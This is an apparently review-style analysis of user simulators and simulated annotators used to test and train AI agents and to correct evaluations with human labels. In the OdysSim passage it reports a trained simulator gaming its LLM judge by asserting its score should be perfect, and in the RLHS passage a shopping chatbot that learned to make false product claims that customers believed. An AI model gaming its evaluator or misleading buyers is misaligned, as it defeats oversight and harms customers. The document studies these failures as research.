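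Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people in the United States and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. With most general-purpose models as simulators, the agent appeared to perform better than it did with people.

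One reason is that simulated customers are easier to help. In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained more directly when something went wrong.

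Simulators also tended to rate the agent more favorably than people did. Customers answered a survey after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 answered it for the same conversations. GPT-5.1's average rating of how human-like the agent seemed was 1.11 points higher than the customers', on a question with only three options. It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the task was complete.

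The automatic success measure often disagrees with people's judgments. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it counted as successes. The inflated success rates therefore show that agents reach the correct database state more often with simulated customers, but they don't measure how much less satisfied real customers would be.

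### Accuracy for different groups of people

An average success rate can also look right because errors cancel. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were set by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded with a GPT-4o customer in five attempts, from never to always, so the simulated average was 50%. With people in the United States, the same agent's average was fairly close, at 45.2%. But its success rate with people was 30.8% on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%.

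Seshadri and colleagues measured such gaps by averaging the absolute difference between the human and simulated success rates across the levels. They call this average expected calibration error, and it was 15.1 points for participants in the United States.

Some of that error probably comes from how they chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. Success rates in a second round of simulated conversations would also have moved towards the middle. Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this problem by defining difficulty from the average over all their simulators. By their measure, GPT-4o's error was 9.6 points, while separate groups of people differed from each other by 8.1. So the better-calibrated simulators produced success rates almost as close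 to people's as those of separate groups of people were to each other.

The comparison between groups of people is more robust because everyone did tasks from the same set. Seshadri and colleagues recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
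| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The gap in success between the two American groups remained after adjustments for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The study can't separate dialect from race, since the two coincide in its sample. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

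Much of the difference in calibration follows from the difference in success rates. A simulator with an average success rate of 50% can't be well calibrated for a group whose average is 39%, however realistic its messages are. Using one simulated customer for everyone hides that the agent serves some people worse.

Simulation could also lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the agent alone for 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those in simulation. Real customers caused failures more often than simulated ones did, for example by misunderstanding something or making an ambiguous request. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and pay less attention to how it handles confused customers.

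Neither study shows whether simulators rank agents as people do, because each tested only one agent with human customers. Skill at drawing out missing information helps an agent little when the customer volunteers everything, so the inflation may well differ between agents. Testing this would require people to try at least two agents on the same tasks.

### Do stronger models make better simulated users?

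The results so far don't support a general rule that better models are better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them compare conversational behaviour, one compares survey answers, and one is based on calibration error. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Among OpenAI's models, newer ones tended to score higher, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, both well below the small and older Qwen2.5 7B at 69.5.

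Telling the simulator to act more like a person didn't help either. On 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *Lost in Simulation*, giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, barely changed it for Nigeria and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

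*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users of a public chatbot. A language model described how each user behaved, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread over the groups, with 0 meaning identical. Two sets of real users differed by 0.03 or less. The smallest gap between a simulator and real users was 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. Larger models were often no better than smaller ones from the same family.

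Seven simulators appear in both studies, so we can check whether a good simulated customer is also a good simulated chatbot user.

| Simulator | τ-bench index (higher is closer to people) | Gap on coding (lower is closer) | Gap on writing (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 0.343 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.6 | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
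| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 0.334 | 0.533 |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.247 | 0.531 |

The rankings are nearly opposite. The rank correlation between the τ-bench index and closeness to people is −0.68 on coding and −0.75 on writing. Seven models are too few to conclude that the two abilities conflict, but researchers can't assume that a simulator that does well in one setting will do well in the other.

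### Simulators trained on human conversations

Other researchers had trained two small models, UserLM-8B and HumanLM-opinion, specifically to behave like people, which makes sense because chat assistants learn to be helpful, clear and agreeable, and real users are often none of these. Yet both models did poorly on τ-bench, and agents succeeded less often with such models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions. Mehri and colleagues' results were more favourable, and HumanLM-opinion almost tied for first on coding. However, UserLM-8B had trained on conversations that overlap with the test data.

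Newer training methods do better. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model partly on the original PRISM conversations. During training, a language model compared the simulator's messages with real ones and rewarded the simulator when the two were hard to tell apart. Human judges then saw pairs of messages for held-out users, one real and one simulated, and mistook the simulated message for the real one 57% of the time in chatbot conversations and 50% in Reddit comments. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the model slightly overshot on chat, perhaps by matching people's idea of how a person writes. In tests with an LLM judge, the much larger GPT-5 was little better than the 8-billion-parameter model before this training.

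The judges assessed who had written a message, but nobody tested whether the simulator would prefer the same assistant as the person it imitated. Its messages could therefore be convincing even if its preferences were inaccurate.

Training against an LLM judge also brings back circular validation. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter simulator on a large collection of human behaviour, using rewards from 23 tasks. Some early versions learned to exploit the judge. In a social role-play, the model inserted statements that its relationship score should be perfect, and elsewhere it gave bland replies such as "I'm fine" that gave the judge little to mark wrong. The researchers largely removed these habits by adding a detector and changing the rewards. But on the tasks that need a judge, the final scores came from the same judge configuration as the rewards.

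The τ-bench results are better evidence, because the training did not include customer service. The *OdysSim* model scored 93.2 there for reacting to the agent as people do, while comparing groups of people with each other gave 93.5. However, the model didn't beat DeepSeek-V3.1 on the overall index.

Another trained simulator, Ditto, won 6 of 10 benchmarks in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026). But when *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested Ditto and GPT-5.5 on the index built from *OdysSim*'s 23 tasks, Ditto scored 53.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 64.1. This is another sign that which simulator looks most human depends largely on the benchmark.

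The newest evidence for trained simulators comes from Phan and colleagues (October 2026), who trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, people's own reports of what they were thinking, and 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading general-purpose models played the customer. With the specially trained simulators they tested, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with people.

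The human figure needs checking, though, because it is identical to the earlier result for GPT-5.2, a different agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, GPT-5.5 might be a better agent, and some of the apparent inflation would be real improvement. A simulator that brought GPT-5.5's success rate down to 63.6% would then be too difficult to be realistic.

They also trained agents with their simulator. These agents averaged 29.54 points across eight environments, compared with 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and did better with each of nine simulators that neither group had trained with. This rules out the simplest kind of overfitting, in which an agent learns only the habits of the simulator it trained with. But all nine simulators were language models, so the gain could depend on something that simulators have in common and people lack.

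Trained simulators also have a practical disadvantage for personalised methods. They often copy human behaviour better than prompted ones, but *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that they are harder to adapt to new user profiles. A simulator has to adapt in this way to play several hundred specific people, as GPT-4o did in *PRISM-X*.

The released *PRISM-X* data would allow a direct test without recruiting anyone. A trained simulator could use the same transcripts to rank the same four models for each participant. To be useful for personalisation, it would have to identify the person's favourite much more often than GPT-4o's 40.1%, and more often than the same simulator given someone else's profile.

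## Feedback methods tried on simulated annotators and then on people: DxHF and hindsight feedback

Researchers also use simulated annotators to test changes in how people give feedback, such as using a new labelling screen or asking for feedback later. For this, the simulator has to react to the change as people would, which is harder than matching their labels. Two papers from 2025 tested such a change on simulated annotators and then on people, so we can compare at least some of the predictions with what people did.

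### Splitting responses into claims

Annotators who compare two long answers may skim them and miss differences. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a labelling screen that shows each response as a list of short claims. GPT-4o splits every sentence into claims that each carry one piece of information. Another model rates how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses. Annotators can still read the full text.

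Before recruiting anyone, Shi and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated annotators. GPT-4o supplied all the scores, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (extremely helpful), but each annotator calculated a response's total, s, in its own way:

- The baseline annotator scores the whole response at once.
- The decomposition annotator scores each claim and adds up the scores.
- The ranking annotator does the same but leaves out claims with a relevance below 0.3.
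- The linking annotator takes the ranking annotator's total and adds the scores of claims that closely match a claim in the other response, so some claims count twice.

Each annotator then chooses response A with this probability:

P(A) = σ(β(s(A) − s(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a consistency parameter, β. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the higher-scoring response more reliably. Shi and colleagues varied β from 0 to 10 on 50 pairs from Anthropic-HH and counted how often the choice matched the dataset's human label.

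The linking annotator was the most accurate at every β, followed by the ranking annotator. Below β = 2, all three annotators that used claims beat the baseline. Shi and colleagues concluded that decomposition improves accuracy, especially when annotators are uncertain. The correct answers came from people, so GPT-4o wasn't tested against its own judgments, but there is a problem with how the scores enter the formula.

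### A benefit that comes from adding up scores

Suppose GPT-4o scores one response 0.8 and the other 0.7. Each response contains eight claims, and their scores also average 0.8 for the first response and 0.7 for the second. Splitting the text has added no information, but the claim scores add up to 6.4 and 5.6, so the gap is eight times as large.

| How the annotator scores a response | Gap between the responses | Picks the better one at β = 1 | Picks the better one at β = 10 |
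|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0.1 | 52% | 73% |
| Average of eight claims | 0.1 | 52% | 73% |
| Sum of eight claims | 0.8 | 69% | 99.97% |

Adding up the scores of eight claims has the same effect as multiplying β by eight. The baseline annotator's two scores can differ by at most 1, so at β = 1 it can't be right more than 73% of the time, however good GPT-4o's scores are. The other annotators don't have this limit. Much of the predicted benefit for inconsistent annotators therefore follows from the scoring rule, and would appear even if claims were no easier to judge than whole texts.

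Shi and colleagues call the total an average, but their formula doesn't divide by the number of claims, and their results look more like sums. Accuracy with decomposition levelled off above β = 3, and they attribute this to noise from treating all claims equally. Large gaps between the two responses' totals would produce the same plateau, because the annotator's choices would already be close to certain. With a gap of 0.1, the annotator would pick the better response only 57% of the time at β = 3, and its accuracy would still be rising.

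Summing also favours the response with more claims, so ten claims that score 0.6 each beat eight that score 0.7 each. Shi and colleagues limited this problem by excluding pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, but responses of similar length can still contain different numbers of claims.

### DxHF with 160 people

The main human study recruited 160 people through Prolific. Each person chose the more helpful response in five pairs shown on the DxHF screen and five shown on an ordinary one. The pairs came from the simulation's dataset, excluding conversations that needed professional knowledge. Participants matched the existing human label on 66.3% of pairs with DxHF and 61.6% without it. The p-value of 0.03 implies that the true gain could plausibly be between about half a percentage point and nine points. The study used only ten different pairs, so it gives weaker evidence about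 other conversations than about other people.

DxHF added 18 seconds to the average comparison, but the gain in accuracy may justify the extra time. Accuracy rose from 11.6 to 16.3 points above chance, and a label's value for measuring a preference grows with the square of that margin, so one DxHF label is worth nearly two ordinary ones. DxHF therefore yields more information per hour if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 19 seconds. Most probably did, since the whole session of ten comparisons and two tutorials lasted around half an hour. Errors in the existing labels also limit measured accuracy. If a quarter of them are wrong, as *RLTHF* assumed for this dataset, an annotator who was always right would score 75%.

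As the simulation predicted, people did better with DxHF. But we can't say whether the benefit was smaller for people than in the simulation, because the paper shows the simulated accuracies only as curves and doesn't estimate β for the participants. The invented example gives some idea of the difference. An annotator who picks the better response 61.6% of the time when the gap is 0.1 would pick it 98% of the time when the gap is 0.8. People reached 66.3%, which is what we would expect if the gap had grown 1.4 times rather than eight times. The actual simulated accuracies must have been lower than 98%, since GPT-4o's scores sometimes favour the wrong response.

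The prediction that uncertain annotators would benefit most has some support. The 138 participants who did not give the highest certainty rating gained 6.4 points. Given the overall average, this implies that the other 22 did about six points worse with DxHF, but that group is too small to show that the screen harmed them, or even that they differed from the rest. Stated certainty is also different from β, because a person can be sure of every answer and still choose inconsistently.

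A smaller study tested ranking and linking separately. Each of 36 people made three comparisons with the full screen, three without links and three without the shading for relevance. They were right on 66.7%, 65.7% and about 63% of pairs, respectively. The simulation had predicted higher accuracy with the full screen than without links, but people got only one more answer right with the full screen, out of 108 comparisons on each. No simulated annotator used links without ranking, so there was no prediction for the screen without shading. People rated the full screen as more useful. Neither study included a screen with claims alone, so the simplest prediction from the simulation, that splitting the text helps by itself, has not been tested on people.

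Shi and colleagues didn't train a model on the new labels either. They say the design suits factual comparisons better than judgements of tone or coherence, and one participant warned that annotators might analyse the claims without reading the text as a whole. Training a model on DxHF labels might therefore make its responses more informative but less pleasant to read.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome

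DxHF helps people judge what a response contains, but it can't help them judge advice whose quality depends on what happens later. A customer may be pleased with a shopping assistant that promises exactly the right television, then change their mind when the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on immediate feedback rewards such promises. Their method shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback.

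They tested it on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot knows the price and eight features of three options. The customer can't see the features and has one firm requirement. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, talked to the chatbot, and chose an option or left without buying. It also compared the service from two chatbots. These comparisons produced 11,000 preference data points for each task, 10,000 of them for training. Llama also simulated the outcomes.

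Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on feedback given before the outcome and another on feedback given after it. In the main version, called partial hindsight, buyers learn only whether their purchase meets the requirement. The researchers evaluated the chatbots by the buyer's utility, which is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

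In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have it, and A costs $1,860 while C costs $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its description doesn't give the resolution. Buying C gives a utility of 1, and buying A gives 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

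With simulated customers, Llama 2 7B shopping chatbots trained with DPO had an average utility of −0.51 after immediate feedback and 0.18 after partial hindsight. The first figure is lower than it would have been if every customer had left without buying. With PPO, the figures were −0.71 and 0.18.

Part of this result also follows from the setup. With hindsight feedback, the simulated customer learns whether the product is suitable, and suitability is the main part of utility, so the second chatbot was trained on something close to the final measure. The harm from immediate feedback is more informative. Nobody told the first chatbot to mislead customers, and it learned to do so because the simulated customer believed false claims and rewarded them.

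### Hindsight feedback with 200 people

The human study covered only shopping. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific and assigned each to one of ten scenarios and one of two chatbots. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and the chatbot gave prewritten replies. Participants then decided whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the regret rate is calculated from that choice.

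| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, simulated customers (Llama 2 7B chatbots) | −0.51 | 0.18 |
| Utility, people (Llama 3 8B chatbots) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People's rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People's regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The study with people confirmed the simulation's main prediction, that hindsight training raises utility. Utility rose by 0.59 points with people, give or take about 0.2, and by 0.69 in simulation. These figures come from different base models, so their similarity may be a coincidence, but both clearly show an increase. As the simulation also predicted, people felt let down by the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and their rating of it fell by more than a point once they knew the outcome.

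People seem to have rated the misleading chatbot much lower than the simulated customers did. In simulation, the Llama 2 chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5. People gave the Llama 3 version 3.74, about the same as they gave the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback. The different base model may explain some of this, but people may also distrust sales talk and rate it lower than Llama does. If so, feedback from real customers would reward exaggeration less, and immediate feedback would do less damage in practice than in the simulation.

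The study can't settle this, because people supplied none of the training labels. They judged finished chatbots that had learned from a simulated customer. The results show that a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight served people better, which is the method's purpose, but they don't show how a chatbot trained on people's immediate feedback would behave.

Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with people directly. In ten scenarios from the training data, 30 people each chose between two chatbots, and the simulator matched the majority in all ten. It also matched 95% of people's actions. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a simulator that matched the majority in only 70% of scenarios would still have about a 3% chance of a perfect score. The study with 200 people is stronger evidence because it used the trained chatbots' own replies.

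Each participant took about five minutes and earned $1.10, so pay for the main study came to about $220. Liang and colleagues don't report how much time the hindsight step added. They simulate the outcome because, with real purchases, the evaluator might have to wait days for it. Their human study also kept the simulation's simplifications, so participants had one firm requirement, no reviews to consult and none of their own money at stake. People may react differently in real shops.

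### When simulator and learner share a theory of choice

Shi and colleagues' simulation uses the same formula that reward models and DPO use to learn from labels. Liang and colleagues' mathematical argument for hindsight makes the same assumption about the evaluator. If people choose in some other way, testing with a simulator that uses the formula will not reveal the learner's mistake. Changing β does not fix this form of the inverse crime, because β affects how noisy the choices are but not the reason for them.

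Research on simulated robots has examined this problem most closely. There, the learner infers a reward for each step from a teacher's choices between clips of behaviour. The scripted teachers in *B-Pref* add up the rewards in each clip and prefer the higher total:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(R_A − R_B)), where R = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

Here r_t is the reward at step t of a clip with H steps, and a γ below 1 gives recent steps more weight. The perfect teacher has an infinite β, so it never errs. Other teachers have β = 1, flip 10% of their answers, skip pairs in which neither clip shows much success, or call close pairs equal. Two leading algorithms learned fairly well from correct labels but often poorly from teachers that gave wrong ones. On a walking task with a four-legged robot, teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the perfect teacher.

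This variety helps expose fragile algorithms. But every teacher in the benchmark judges a clip by the sum of its rewards, and so do the learners.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, questioned that shared assumption. They describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the car hits the wall, but most people would probably prefer the second.

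They propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is:

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

V is the best total reward obtainable from a given position. Suppose a van loses $1 for each step it takes and starts five steps from its destination, so V(start) = −5. In the first clip, it takes two steps towards the destination, so V(end) = −3 and regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second, it takes two steps away, so V(end) = −7 and regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a teacher that adds up rewards is equally likely to pick either. A teacher that favours lower regret, with β = 1, picks the first clip 98% of the time.

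### Do people add up rewards?

To find out which theory describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and paid for each step. After excluding people who hadn't understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They then tested each theory on choices it hadn't been fitted to. The typical probability given to a person's actual choice was 54% under summed reward and 57% under regret, compared with 50% for guessing (the average losses, measured as −log of the probability, were 0.62, 0.57 and 0.69).

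Regret is the better description, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation must be ordinary inconsistency. Knox and colleagues also designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route, which makes it hard to judge exactly by regret. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people's choices still depended on where the van started and ended, which summed reward alone can't explain.

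How much the wrong theory hurt the learner's driving depended on the amount of data. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret learner found near-optimal driving more often, but with several hundred or more, both learners always found it. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the summed-reward learner. Without those pairs, that learner drove worse than a van that moved at random. This failure could easily have gone unnoticed in a simulation whose teachers add up rewards, because the learner's theory of them would have been correct.

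A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by summed reward. The learner then estimates each action's advantage, or how it compares with the best available action, and treats that estimate as reward. The estimate can still be a helpful signal.

*Preference Transformer*, a later paper that used human labels, also criticizes summed reward but proposes a different fix. Its method lets some moments in a clip count more than others and lets rewards depend on what happened earlier. With human labels on a set of maze tasks, the method scored 49.4, compared with 20.2 for the standard method that adds up rewards and 58.8 for an agent trained on the true reward. The scripted teacher disagreed with people partly because it ignored which way the robot was heading.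 The paper doesn't compare its model of preferences with one based on regret, so its results support the objection to summed reward more than any particular replacement.

The human labels in *Preference Transformer* came from the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) instead crowdsourced feedback for similar tasks, and warns that the experimental set-up and the number of annotators can change final performance significantly. Scripted teachers are still common, as in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Labelling time is a weak excuse for using them in this field, since most of the datasets in *Preference Transformer* took people ten minutes or less to label, and the slowest took between one and two hours.

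### What a favourable simulation can rule out

A simulation in which annotators choose exactly as the learner expects is an easy test, so failing it is informative. Knox and colleagues ran such a test on 100 random versions of the delivery game, generating labels from each theory and training a learner that assumed the same theory. At every amount of data, the summed-reward learner reached near-optimal driving less often than the regret learner. Human irrationality can't explain this result, because all the labels were simulated.

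They also proved that some failures persist with unlimited labels. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A perfectly consistent teacher that compares total rewards gives the same labels in both cases, because it prefers winning to safety and safety to losing. The learner therefore can't tell whether to gamble. If the teacher is noisy (finite β), the learner can infer the size of the prize from how often the teacher makes each choice, so the problem becomes solvable in this case.

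Liang and colleagues' simulation exposed a weakness in their method. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only A. The customer bought A and learned that it was suitable, so had no reason to complain that the chatbot had left out the cheaper option. Before recruiting any human participants, a developer could find this flaw in simulation and decide to reveal more about the other options.

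In the DxHF simulation, the annotator that simply added up all the claims apparently lost its lead over the baseline above β = 2, even though the scoring rule favoured it. Splitting a text without marking the important parts may therefore do little for careful annotators.

Varying β can also show whether the choice between two designs depends on how consistent the annotators are. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies, so both designs need the same scale. Shi and colleagues could have averaged the claim scores to get a shared scale, then chosen the β at which the simulated baseline matched people's 61.6% accuracy on the ordinary screen. The simulation would then have predicted a specific accuracy for DxHF, which they could have checked against the second half of the human study.

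## How a small human sample can correct or overturn a simulated result

In most of the studies so far, researchers ran a simulation and a human study separately and compared the results. They can also combine the two in one estimate, using a simulator to label thousands of items and a few hundred human labels to measure the simulator's error.

### Correcting a simulated average

The usual way to correct a simulated result with a small human sample comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The simulator labels a large set of items, and both people and the simulator label a small random sample from the same source. On that sample, the average simulated label minus the average human label estimates the simulator's bias. Subtracting this estimate from the simulated average on the large set removes the bias. The correction works however bad the simulator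 is, but a bad simulator makes the result noisier, sometimes noisier than an estimate from the human labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean on the large set − simulated mean on the human-labelled items)

At λ = 0 the formula does not use the simulator, and at λ = 1 it applies the full correction. The term in brackets measures how typical the human-labelled items were. If the simulator scores a method higher on those items than on the large set, the sample probably favoured that method, so the human mean should be adjusted down a little. The better the simulated labels track the human ones, the larger λ should be, and the researcher can estimate the best value from the data.

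The formula requires human labels on a random sample of the outputs that the researcher wants to compare. Labels from an existing preference dataset won't work, because the simulator's bias on those responses may differ from its bias on a newly trained model's responses. For the same reason, each method needs its own correction.

The simulator must also be independent of the human labels in the sample, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states. If a researcher adjusts the judge's prompt until the judge matches people on those 400 items, the judge will look less biased there than it is elsewhere. The simple solution is to set aside some human labels for adjusting the prompt. When the labels must also train the predictor, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a method that uses them more efficiently than such a split.

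### An invented example with 400 human labels

Suppose a simulator compares a new method with a baseline on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new method on 60%. People judge another 400 prompts from the same source and prefer the new method on 55%. The simulator prefers it on 61% of those 400 and agrees with people on 70%. These figures imply the following counts:

| | Simulator prefers new method | Simulator prefers baseline |
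|---|---|---|
| People prefer new method | 172 | 48 |
| People prefer baseline | 72 | 108 |

With λ = 1, the estimate is 55 + (60 − 61) = 54%. Its standard error depends mostly on how much the human and simulated labels differ from item to item. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the labels differ on 30% of items and the average difference across all items is −0.06, so the variance of the difference is 0.30 − 0.06² = 0.296. The simulated labels on the large set have a variance of 0.24. The standard error is therefore √(0.296/400 + 0.24/10,000), or 2.8 points. With the human labels alone, it is √(0.55 × 0.45/400), or 2.5 points, so the full correction makes the estimate less precise.

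The best λ is the covariance between human and simulated labels, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the simulated labels, where n is 400 and N is 10,000. The calculation takes four steps:

1. The covariance is 172/400 − 0.55 × 0.61 = 0.0945.
2. The variance of the simulated labels is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238, so λ = 0.0945 / (1.04 × 0.238) = 0.38.
3. The estimate is 55 + 0.38 × (60 − 61) = 54.6%.
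4. Its variance is 0.2475/400 − 0.0945² / (416 × 0.238) = 0.00053, so its standard error is 2.3 points.

Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 470 of them (0.2475/0.00053). The 10,000 simulated labels therefore added as much precision as about 70 more human labels, which would cost $21 at AlpacaFarm's price.

The human labels affect the conclusion much more than the simulated ones do. The simulation alone gives a seemingly precise 95% interval of 59% to 61%. The corrected interval, 50.1% to 59.1%, excludes the simulator's figure of 60% and only just supports the claim that people prefer the new method.

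Another approach uses the simulator's two error rates. In the example, the simulator labels as wins 78% of the new method's real wins and 40% of its losses. If b is the true win rate, then 0.60 = 0.78b + 0.40(1 − b), which gives b = 52%. But if the error rates come only from these 400 labels, the estimate's standard error is about 6 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimation and lets them vary between kinds of output. Such methods are most attractive when a researcher already knows the error rates well, which is unlikely for a newly trained model.

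### How much a correction can save

More simulated labels would barely help in the example. Any number of them can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated labels. Here ρ is 0.39, so 400 human labels can be as informative as 472 at most. The table shows how this maximum depends on agreement if the win rates on the sample stay at 55% and 61%.

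| Agreement between simulator and people | Most that 400 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 414 |
| 65% | 436 |
| 70% | 472 |
| 80% | 620 |
| 90% | 1,119 |

AlpacaFarm's simulator and the Qwen labels in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with people on 65% of pairs or fewer. At that rate, simulated labels barely reduce the number of human labels needed.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit for cases where each answer is either right or wrong (or wins or loses). If the judge scores a model's answers correctly no more often than the model succeeds, ρ² is at most 0.5, so no unbiased method can more than double the value of randomly sampled human labels. The limit is higher for a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the corresponding limit for prediction-powered inference is a factor of four.

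They tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong scoring, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answer helped a little, but the factor stayed below two for models as good as the judge. Other studies they review also found gains below 100%, and rarely above 50%. The models in these tests are old now, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model under test. Developers of the strongest models still have no stronger judge.

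Dorner and colleagues also show why an uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two better models answer those same 80 correctly, and one gets 90 right in total while the other gets 95. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, the first model loses 10 points on questions it got right and the judge got wrong, so it scores 90. The second loses 15 points in the same way and scores 85.

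High agreement doesn't rule this out. A judge that agrees with the true scores on 85% of items can still be off by 15 points in either direction, so the order of two models is certain only if they differ by more than 30 points. Even an unbiased judge can be useless, such as one that approves responses at random but as often as people do. Its average is right, and its agreement with people may be high. But the researcher doesn't know that its bias is zero, and measuring the bias takes as many human labels as measuring the approval rate directly.

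The limit of two does not apply to some tasks, either because judging is much easier than doing them or because there is enough data to train a specialised judge. The limit does apply to cheap human labels. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they judge, adding their labels is at best as useful as doubling the number of expert labels.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

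*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a model may label data in a person's place. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts in favour of both.

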